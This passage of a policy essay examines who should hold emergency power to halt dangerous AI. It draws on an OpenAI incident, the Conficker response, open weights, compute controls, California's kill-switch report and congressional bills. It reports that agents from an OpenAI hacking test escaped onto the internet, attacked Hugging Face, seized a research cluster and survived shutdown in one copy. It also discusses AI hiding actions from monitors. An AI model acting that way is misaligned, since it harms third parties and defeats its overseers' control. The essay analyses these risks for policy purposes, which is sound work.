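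Attributing the attack depended even more on sharing information. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face had a record of the attack and OpenAI had the agents. A common office that received technical traces from both could have matched them, even with no power to give orders. The Decoder reports that METR wants something similar, with AI companies systematically logging such incidents and opening the most serious to deeper investigation. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major developers.

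The investigators also need to be free to choose what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June and the six days after Hugging Face expelled the agents. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of all three. OpenAI is frank about its mistakes in that account, and it admitted its role the day after discovering it. American law did not require the admission, as Booth notes, and another company might have kept quiet.

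Most of the delay came from poor communication within OpenAI rather than from the division between companies. About seven weeks passed between the sighting in May and the end of the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July whom to call, OpenAI might have stopped its tests up to six days sooner. That shorter delay was still harmful, because the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had full control of a cluster of research computers.

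### Who decides to stop

OpenAI had a single chain of command on 27 June, and it made the wrong decision. Responders had already traced the suspicious activity to the hacking test, so they knew which system to stop, and they had the power to stop it. The decision to resume testing on 7 July also turned out badly, because the agents were back on the internet the next day. Nobody outside the company could object to either decision because they didn't know it was being made.

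On 19 July, OpenAI took its first steps to stop the tests five and a half hours after the alert. The agents took control of the research cluster during that time. A committee of several companies would almost certainly have needed longer to act.

OpenAI then centralised its incident response. It is drawing up rules on how serious a sign must be before staff escalate it, which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers, and eventually wants to automate the whole shutdown procedure for severe cases.

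OpenAI has decided to count both doubt and silence as votes for a halt. This will cause false alarms, but a company can easily restart a test, whereas nobody can reverse a break-in. The same rule would be far more disruptive for a service that hospitals or banks depend on. OpenAI would also need to prevent its agents from learning to set off or suppress the alarm, since the agents in July reached some of the company's security tools.

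Centralising the response also made a larger halt possible. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company describes the resulting delay to research as significant, but it could impose the halt without negotiating with anyone. This does not mean that one authority should run incident response for the whole industry. OpenAI could order the halt because it owned the machines, employed the staff and could read every record, and a government agency would start with none of these advantages.

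### A response with nobody in charge

Organisations with no common authority over them have contained a fast-spreading program before. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), began infecting Windows machines in November 2008. Overnight, the number of infected computers probing one research institute's network rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000. By late December the worm had infected at least a million machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that manage internet names worked together against it.

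Every day, each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's unknown author needed to register only one of these addresses to take command of a vast number of machines. Once researchers had worked out the formula, defenders could register the addresses first, but they had to register all of them every day for as long as the infection lasted. The security company FireEye had tried this alone against an earlier network of infected computers and could afford it for only about two weeks.

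The defenders against the Conficker worm set up a mailing list on 28 January 2009 and met at a conference in Atlanta a week later. When they announced the Conficker Working Group on 12 February, about twelve weeks after the outbreak, they had closed off every address the worm would use for the next ten days by registering the addresses themselves.

No member could give orders to the others, but a few had a great deal of control. Three companies managed names ending in .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names worldwide, waived its registration fees. The Chinese authorities agreed to help as soon as a public holiday ended, and quickly shut down every .cn address that the worm might use. According to some analysts, the authorities took over addresses that already had owners without checking who they were, which saved time but harmed people who had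 done nothing wrong.

The author responded in late February with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the bodies that ran those domains to cooperate. Some wanted a court order before blocking an address that somebody already owned, and a few said their law did not allow what the group was asking. Most cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every address.

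The group had already made two serious mistakes, on 10 and 17 March, when members failed to register an address they should have and more computers switched to the new version. Nearly a million switched in all. Infected machines could now also pass updates directly to each other. On 8 April, only weeks after the group's enormous effort to block the addresses, the author used this second method to install software for sending spam and selling fake security products.

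Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the Working Group had kept the worm's author from controlling most of the infected machines. But members called the clean-up an outright failure, because at least five million computers were still infected in 2010. Nobody had identified the author either, despite Microsoft's $250,000 reward. Blocking the addresses required about a hundred organisations to cooperate, while cleaning up required millions of owners to act.

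The favourable verdict on the response to Conficker comes from 15 participants, who also commented on a draft. The Rendon Group acknowledges that Conficker's author may not have tried very hard, or may have been scared off by the publicity. The case is therefore stronger evidence that organisations can cooperate in this way than that their cooperation averted a disaster.

Competing companies trusted the Conficker Working Group because it had no hierarchy through which a rival could overrule them. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also stresses the importance of trust. But by late March the mailing list had grown to at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was on the list. The group split into smaller teams, and its members later recommended hiring two or three permanent staff to keep track of tasks. The US government contributed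 little; one member described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Members disagreed about whether they would have wanted more government involvement.

AI agents would be harder for such a group to counter. Conficker's machines mostly waited for instructions, so its defenders had time to recruit one another. The agents in July chose their own next steps, and their attack on Hugging Face took less time than the Conficker defenders needed to go from a mailing list to a meeting. A voluntary network could still work at that speed if its members had agreed beforehand whom to call and what each would disconnect. After Conficker, ICANN began such preparations by looking for a named security contact in every country.

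### What a shutdown order can reach

OpenAI alone held the models that attacked Hugging Face, so they were much easier to stop than Conficker, but stopping them still took ten days. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July it found another version still running. A developer can fully carry out an order to shut down a model only if it knows where every copy is. If the agents had copied the model's weights to outside machines, OpenAI could not have shut down every copy by itself.

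A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control over who runs it. The developer can still switch off its own service and decline to release a successor. Cloud companies can stop hosting the model for their customers, though each is subject to its own country's laws. But an order to shut the model down won't stop a copy on hardware whose owner ignores the order or is unknown. A single decision can therefore stop every copy only before the developer publishes the weights.

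Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to release its weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). For those twelve days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot still controlled the weights. If they had found a serious danger, Moonshot could have kept the weights private, or the Chinese government could have compelled it to. Neither could have done much about the danger once the weights were public.

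The gap of about three months that Raschka measured in December also limits what a government can achieve by ordering a closed model withdrawn because of a dangerous new ability. The order will delay the danger by only about three months unless, before open-weight developers catch up, researchers find a way to make the ability safe, possible victims strengthen their defences, or governments extend the halt to developers who publish weights.

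Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 4 months on its capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The difference suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are, perhaps because developers train on similar questions. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking, the ability that mattered in July, was 6 to 7 months.

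OpenAI's research model was unreleased, so its rivals may have been further behind it than these figures suggest. Still, OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open ones, would soon be able to do what its agents had done. A full explanation of the agents' behaviour appeared three months after the behaviour was first seen. If the next developer takes as long to understand a similar problem, an open-weight model with the same abilities could be available before anyone else has read the report.

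### Chips and data centres

AI hardware is much harder to spread than model weights, so a central authority could still control the hardware after a model becomes public. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The five American companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute could switch off or refuse most large-scale AI work. Like the managers of .com and .org in 2009, they are few enough to coordinate directly.

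How much their cooperation would achieve depends on what the order is meant to stop. Training a frontier model takes many chips for months, so an order to a few companies could prevent most attempts. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, they fill three terabytes of memory, or 38 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the model needs a few more chips for its calculations. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, enough to hold some 40,000 copies.

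Most households can't afford a cluster of 40 chips, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can. Controls on compute can therefore prevent people from running a published model on a huge scale, and can delay the training of a more dangerous successor, but they cannot ensure that nobody runs the model.

Cutting off computing power works at different speeds depending on the method. A cloud company can disconnect a customer within hours of identifying them. Stopping the sale of new chips takes months or years to have much effect, because the chips already sold keep working. Chips that needed outside approval to run would narrow this difference, but only for hardware built that way. Containment measures can also prompt evasion. The creator of the Conficker worm got around the blocked addresses as soon as defenders had secured them. Similarly, if governments came to rely on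 a few large data centres to halt AI, anyone who wanted to escape a halt would have a strong reason to make AI run on smaller and more scattered machines.

Concentrating cloud computing in a few companies would make it possible to halt a rogue system, but it also makes control over those companies easier to capture and misuse. A president who could order five cloud companies to disconnect a rogue system could also order them to disconnect a newspaper or a foreign government.

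### Whether wide access helps defenders

Hugging Face's investigation of the attack is good evidence in favour of publishing weights. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and first tried leading commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attacking agents had fewer restrictions than these models. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords left the company's network.

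Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company hosts open models and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the difficulty it described was real. If a halt took capable models away from law-abiding users first, they would have weaker tools than an attacker who kept a private copy.

Closed models could fill some of this need. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models' hacking abilities, and OpenAI (2026) reports that it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. Vetting every likely victim in advance would be better, but nobody had thought to vet Hugging Face. Hugging Face does not see its experience as an argument against filters on commercial models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an emergency.

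That advice requires a good open model, but not necessarily the newest one. GLM-5.2 was adequate for the investigation, though weaker than the best closed models. It was also already public, so Hugging Face could still have used it under a ban on publishing more capable weights from then on. The case is therefore a strong argument against trying to withdraw existing open models, but a weaker one for publishing every new model immediately.

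Attackers can use the same models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment with GLM 5.3, a later model in the same series. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before most users receive the update, and the model used these fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. A defender with the same model could find the flaw equally fast, but users would still be vulnerable until they received the update.

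Software repairs can take months to reach the computers that need them. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a repair for the flaw that the Conficker worm exploited when it appeared about four weeks later. In January 2009, one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still did not have the repair. If AI reduces the time needed to build an attack from weeks to hours while installing repairs remains slow, giving attackers and defenders the same model will favour the attackers.

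Developers could give defenders a better chance by letting them use a new model for some months before publishing its weights, but someone would have to choose which defenders get access. The US government made a similar choice in June, when it decided which "trusted partners" could go back to using Mythos 5.

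## What happens when one body holds emergency authority

In June 2026 the US government used an export control law to stop Anthropic's two newest models, because it had no law for stopping a dangerous AI system. A body with standing emergency authority would already have the power to stop such a system, and companies would know in advance what it could order them to do.

A single body with emergency authority doesn't have to negotiate. The Conficker Working Group, by contrast, needed about twelve weeks to organise its defence, and any member could have declined to help. An authority can also bind a company that disagrees with it, as the June order bound Anthropic. It can prepare for emergencies by keeping a list of the people on call at every developer and cloud company, checking that their shutdown controls work, and running drills to learn what else fails when a model goes offline. These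 drills can include rival companies, whereas a company acting alone can rehearse stopping only its own systems.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued for binding rules in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They called the developers' offers of access to outside evaluators a step forward, but said the companies still decide how much access to give. They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards and the states to keep the right to add their own.

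Legal authority has little effect without the staff to use it. Under one proposed framework, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before its release. But it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. A government could therefore disable the check by cutting CAISI's budget.

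### California's plan

California is closer than most governments to creating an emergency authority over AI. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier models to build in a way to shut them down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He revived the idea in September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), he told officials to study a frontier-model "kill switch" that independent specialists would test regularly.

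The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). So the engineers who know the system would act first, and officials would have fewer occasions to interfere. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the report describes several layers of intervention instead of a simple off switch.

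A trigger that depends on refusal may not work if a company neither refuses nor acts, but instead disputes the evidence or asks for another hour. OpenAI never refused to stop the tests that led to the July break-in, because no official knew enough to ask it to. A law based on the report would need to specify how long a company can delay before its inaction counts as refusal.

The report also recommends that companies develop procedures for shutting down their own models, called containment protocols, and have somebody verify that they work. A shutdown order is useless if the company can't find every copy of the model, and a drill might have shown OpenAI before July that it couldn't.

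Developers currently have 15 days to report most serious incidents to the state. Under the report's proposal, they would have 48 hours, and the 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks would remain. If OpenAI had had to report the 27 June alert that preceded the July break-in, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 June, twelve days before the attack began. But either deadline would apply only if the law counted the event as reportable. In his order, Newsom asked for a definition that would cover a range of loss-of-control incidents. Under a broad definition, OpenAI might have had to report the forbidden internet access that its staff saw in late May.

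A separate power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would give officials a quantity to limit. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI described the measure as a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls it an authority to impose a cap, which the state could have without using it immediately. Officials would impose a cap because research was moving too fast, perhaps before anything had gone wrong, and they might keep it in place for months. They would usually have time to hold a hearing first, so there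 is much less reason to let one person impose a cap than to let one person stop a system that is attacking hospitals.

Newsom's announcement gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an office. A governor can decide quickly and answers to voters, but may also have political reasons to punish a company or spare one. Newsom is widely expected to run for president. The Office of Emergency Services has experience handling crises, but the governor appoints its director. A board with fixed-term members would be harder to pressure but slower to assemble.

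The body with emergency authority will depend on what inspectors report. The state would license private auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, because an auditor hired by a company has a reason to please it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. An emergency authority that heard only from such auditors might learn of a danger late.

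None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would also stop dangerous AI, but they differ in how much they leave to an official's judgement.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would order a halt | Grounds |
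|---|---|---|---|
| California report | Recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November, bill text to follow | The federal government | A model that poses a serious and immediate danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced on 23 July, not law | The Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident |
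| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September, not law | Congress, by passing the act | None needed, because the ban would apply from the start |

The two bills already introduced will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by representatives from both parties, would require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also add what one sponsor calls "targeted emergency authority". According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would set a minimum that states could exceed, and its sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the wording.

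A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). No official would have to declare an emergency, but someone would have to decide which systems had the forbidden traits, and that decision might put a developer out of business. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

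The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives emergency authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Homeland Security Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, he or she may order an AI company to take proportionate action, which can range from suspending one user to shutting down the model. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm its compliance, which inspectors then check.

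The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. That would ruin many firms, but a developer with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue takes in more than that on an average day.

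A covered incident can be any of four things:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

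The bill defines loss of control very broadly. One of its examples is a system that changes its operating rules without permission, which a faulty coding assistant might do. But the bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults) and other structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face. The department could argue that the agents had left the test by then, and OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of it. The text on the sponsor's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted its role, so the drafters could not have had that case in mind.

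The bill covers companies that offer AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that kept its models for internal use would not be covered, at least until the department used its power to revise the definitions.

### Objections and replies

People use AI models to find, read and write information, so an order to shut down a widely used model interrupts the lawful speech of millions. American civil-liberties groups raised a similar objection in 2010 to a Senate bill that would have let the president impose emergency measures on privately owned internet infrastructure. Critics called the bill, which never became law, an "internet kill switch". Its sponsors replied that a 1934 law already gave the president sweeping power over communications in wartime, and that their bill would replace that power with a more precise one.

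Supporters of AI shutdown powers can likewise argue that a statute with defined grounds and a right of appeal would be fairer to companies than an improvised export order. This is a good argument for replacing the older powers, but the AI Kill Switch Act would add a new power and keep the ones the Commerce Department used in June.

Under the bill, non-public information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses, but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an incident justified an order. The Secretary must explain each order to Congress but does not have to publish the explanation.

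Businesses that rely on AI worry about how they would keep operating if the department shut down a model they use, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations could lose it overnight. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is often good enough for the customer, but switching to it wouldn't help if it had the same fault.

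The attorney Parag Amin, quoted by Newsweek, compares shutdown controls to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. Few people object to a company having such controls. The dispute is mostly about who else may use them, and on what evidence.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that whoever holds the power will have to interpret "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" under pressure. A precise list of incidents would give companies more certainty, but it can omit the next one, as the Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing shows. A legislature could combine the two approaches by listing the incidents it can foresee, letting officials act on others that are equally serious, and requiring them to publish their reasons when they do.

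### What governments have done with emergency powers

Governments have long used emergency powers in wars, disasters and unrest. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for them, according to the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). To test whether these provisions help governments cope with natural disasters, they compared how much each country's constitutional emergency rules favour the executive with how many people died there in disasters of similar severity.

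Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. Basic human rights also suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary democracies or autocracies.

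A natural disaster is a better test of emergency powers than an emergency a leader could have invented, because governments don't choose when an earthquake happens. But countries choose their constitutions, and one with a weak civil service or a history of violence might give its leaders strong emergency powers and also handle earthquakes badly, even if the powers did no harm.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the chance of decline were a hypothetical 4% in an ordinary year, it would be 7% under an emergency. At those rates, most emergencies would end without lasting damage, but a country that declared them often would be taking a considerable risk.

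Causation may also run the other way, because a leader who already means to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. In June 1975 an Indian court annulled Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. Within two weeks her government declared an emergency, and it went on to jail opponents and censor the press. Her wish to stay in office came before the declaration. A war or an economic collapse can also cause both an emergency and democratic decline, so the two could be correlated even if emergency powers had no effect on democracy.

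Reverse causation makes the 75% figure an unreliable estimate of the harm that emergency powers do, but it is less reassuring about the powers themselves. If ambitious leaders seek out emergency powers, anyone writing them into an AI law should expect such a leader to hold them eventually. Indira Gandhi, for example, needed legal authority for what she did, and India's constitution provided it.

Neither study included a power as narrow as an AI shutdown order. A state of emergency may allow a government to rule by decree, detain people and postpone elections, whereas an official who can only switch off a model can't directly do any of these things. The finding that emergency powers are more dangerous when they are easy to invoke is the most applicable to shutdown orders.

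### What each safeguard costs in speed

The Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to act on it. The Senate called for a dictator, a consul named one (normally someone other than himself), and the dictator served for at most six months. Sulla and Julius Caesar, who both had armies, later held the office without that limit. For AI, an independent board could declare the emergency and a government department could issue the orders. The AI Kill Switch Act gives both tasks to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary must consult other officials, but they cannot block an order, and the president can dismiss all of them.

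A board that needed six hours to assemble would have been too late to save OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. A law could avoid this delay by letting one official order a halt that would lapse after 72 hours unless the board confirmed it. Containment would then be as fast as under a single decision-maker. The official could still abuse the power for three days, which might be long enough to matter just before an election. The official could also try to reissue the order when it lapsed, so the law would have to forbid a repeat without new evidence.

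Expiry dates on emergency powers don't delay the initial response, but they are a weak limit if the person who declared the emergency can also renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration lapses after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019 to preserve the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

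In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers steadily harder to renew. An ordinary majority of the legislature could keep an emergency going for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, and the two after that 70%. Any further extension would need 80%, so just over a fifth of the members could end the emergency.

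Ackerman had terrorist attacks in mind, after which fear tends to fade, but a dangerous AI model doesn't become safer because two months have passed. If the order to stop it expires before anyone has fixed the fault, the company can lawfully switch it back on, and its lobbyists would have to persuade only a fifth of the legislature to block a renewal. The alternative is to keep the model offline until the developer proves it is safe, but whoever judges the proof can then prolong the halt indefinitely. The AI Kill Switch Act sets neither an expiry date for an order nor a test for lifting one.

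Court review after the event does not slow the first response. But a court cannot restore the lead a company loses when officials stop it by mistake. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a wrongful two-month halt uses up most of that lead. Compensation would help, though the prospect of large payouts might also make officials hesitate over a real danger. Review can also come too late to change the response to the current emergency, and so affect only the next one. Spain locked down in March 2020, and its Constitutional Court did not rule against the measures until July 2021.

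Narrow triggers reduce the opportunities for abuse but increase the risk of waiting too long. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a separate bill to regulate frontier developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that its emergency authority applies only to such risks. Officials could act on a foreseeable risk before anyone had died, but early in an incident they may have little evidence of one. On 12 July an official would have seen an intruder of unknown origin in one software company's systems, and could hardly have shown that 50 lives were at stake.

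The Kill Switch Act also allows an order when an AI system hides what it is doing from its monitors, even if nobody has been harmed. Such a trigger can catch a dangerous system earlier, but investigators may need days to tell deliberate concealment from a fault in the records. When a response has to begin within hours, a broad trigger for a very short order is probably safer than a narrow trigger for an indefinite one.

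### The power to stop AI and the power to direct it

Emergency laws can let an official tell an AI developer what to build, whom to serve and in what order. An official with that power can use the developer's models, which makes it far more useful to anyone planning an AI-enabled coup than the power to shut models down.

An oil pipeline in California had been closed since a spill on the coast in 2015. On 13 March 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to order the pipeline's operator to restart it immediately. Oil was flowing the next day, although the company lacked state permits and a court had ordered it to obtain them first, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*. The California Attorney General alleges in his complaint that the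 company was short of money and had asked Wright for the order. If that is true, the company used a federal emergency power to escape its regulators. An AI developer that wanted to avoid a state's shutdown order would have a similar reason to seek a federal order to keep running.

Officials who can only order shutdowns can still favour a company by using that power selectively. Suppose three companies sell models with the same flaw, and an official orders only one of them to shut down for a month. Even if the order is lawful, that company's customers will move to its competitors, and some will not come back. The official could also do nothing when a politically friendly company had the same problem. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, and only a company that receives one can ask for a review, so nobody could challenge a decision to spare a favourite.

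The bill also lets the Secretary single out particular users. A developer must be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or of the developer's own terms of service. Once the Secretary has determined that an incident has occurred, an emergency order may require such a suspension. An administration could try to use this power against a newspaper or an opposition campaign that had broken a minor term of service. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and a court might well overturn it, but an election campaign could be over before the court ruled.

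One remedy is to require that an order cover every model with the same proven fault, whoever owns it. This need not delay containment, because officials could stop the first model at once and take a few days to test its competitors. The rule would sometimes deprive the public of several useful models at the same time, including people defending their own systems against the original attack. But an official who has to inconvenience friends as well as rivals is less likely to invent an emergency.

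Another remedy is a second authority that can contradict the first. In *Executive Order N-5-26* (March 2026), California Governor Newsom directed the state's chief information security officer to review any company that the federal government newly labels a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the label improper, state agencies will receive guidance on how to keep buying from the company. California cannot cancel the federal decision, but it can reduce the business the company loses.

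If a second authority can also halt AI on its own, a model keeps running only if neither authority objects. If all 50 states had this power, and each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless model, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would do so. A halt in a small state might affect only its residents, but one in California could affect everyone, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to Newsom's September order.

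The hardest system to stop may be one that the government runs for itself. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only organisations that make AI available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover a secret government project with no customers.

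## How the speed of AI progress shifts the balance

A response to a dangerous AI system works only if people can detect the danger, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the harm becomes irreversible. If the warning time is the period between the first sign of danger and irreversible harm, the condition is:

detection time + decision time + action time < warning time

Dispersing control mainly lengthens the decision, while faster AI progress shortens the warning. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of responding.

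| Who responds | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Two years' warning | Three months' warning | One week's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Five negotiating companies | 3 days | 6 weeks | 1 week | 52 days | In time | In time | Too late |
| A treaty conference | 3 days | 18 months | 3 months | About 21 months | In time | Too late | Too late |

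With two years of warning, all three would respond in time, so people could choose between them on other grounds, such as how hard each is to capture. With one week of warning, only the regulator would respond in time.

Three days is an optimistic detection time. In 2026 OpenAI first saw unauthorised messages between its agents about eight weeks before it realised that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. If detection took that long, the regulator would need 58 days and would also miss a one-week deadline. The five companies would need 105 days, too long even for a three-month warning. A central authority can make the decision faster, but only after someone has noticed the danger.

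Even a modest increase in speed can make a slow response fail. Suppose a dangerous ability normally appears two years after its first signs. If AI progress doubles in speed and nothing else changes, the ability appears after one year, long before the treaty conference has finished. An increase of about 15% would be enough to make the conference too late.

### Why speed strengthens both arguments

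Fast progress favours a central authority because it leaves no time for many parties to agree. It also makes such an authority more dangerous in the wrong hands, because a small lead then gives a much larger advantage.

If two developers follow the same path three months apart, the leader is ahead by three months' worth of progress at the historical pace. If both speed up twelvefold and the gap stays at three months, the leader is ahead by what used to be three years' worth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He gives no evidence for the comparison, but if it is even roughly right, a three-month lead that now brings a small commercial advantage could eventually decide a war.

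An official who controlled a central body could give a favoured developer such a lead by ordering all the others to stop for three months. The others might recover at today's pace, but if AI were advancing at twelve times its historical pace, they would lose the equivalent of three years of progress at the historical pace and might never catch up.

Courts, legislators and journalists also have to detect a seizure of power, decide how to respond and act in time to stop it. Spain's Constitutional Court took sixteen months to rule against the lockdown of March 2020. The delay did little harm to Spanish democracy because the government was not trying to entrench itself. A plotter with rapidly improving AI might need far less time. Amodei warns that the speed of AI progress, together with the power that intelligence brings, makes a surprise seizure of power possible.

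Slow progress weakens both the argument for central control and the argument against it. If a warning comes years ahead, five companies or even fifty governments have time to agree, so they have less need for one body that can act alone. Such a body would also be less dangerous, because rivals could catch up with whoever it favoured and voters could remove the people who misused it.

But slow progress helps only if people use the extra time. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and thinks the measures policymakers were starting to consider were at least a year behind the technology. He accepts that this slowness is often sensible, because governments should not use their grave powers hastily. Early legislation was also difficult because nobody knew what form the risks would take. By the time the evidence was strong enough to persuade legislators, much of the time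 to prepare had passed.

### How much AI is speeding up its own development

Takeoff speed depends largely on how much AI can accelerate AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI and METR published measurements of how many research tasks AI agents can finish and how quickly a company's models are improving.

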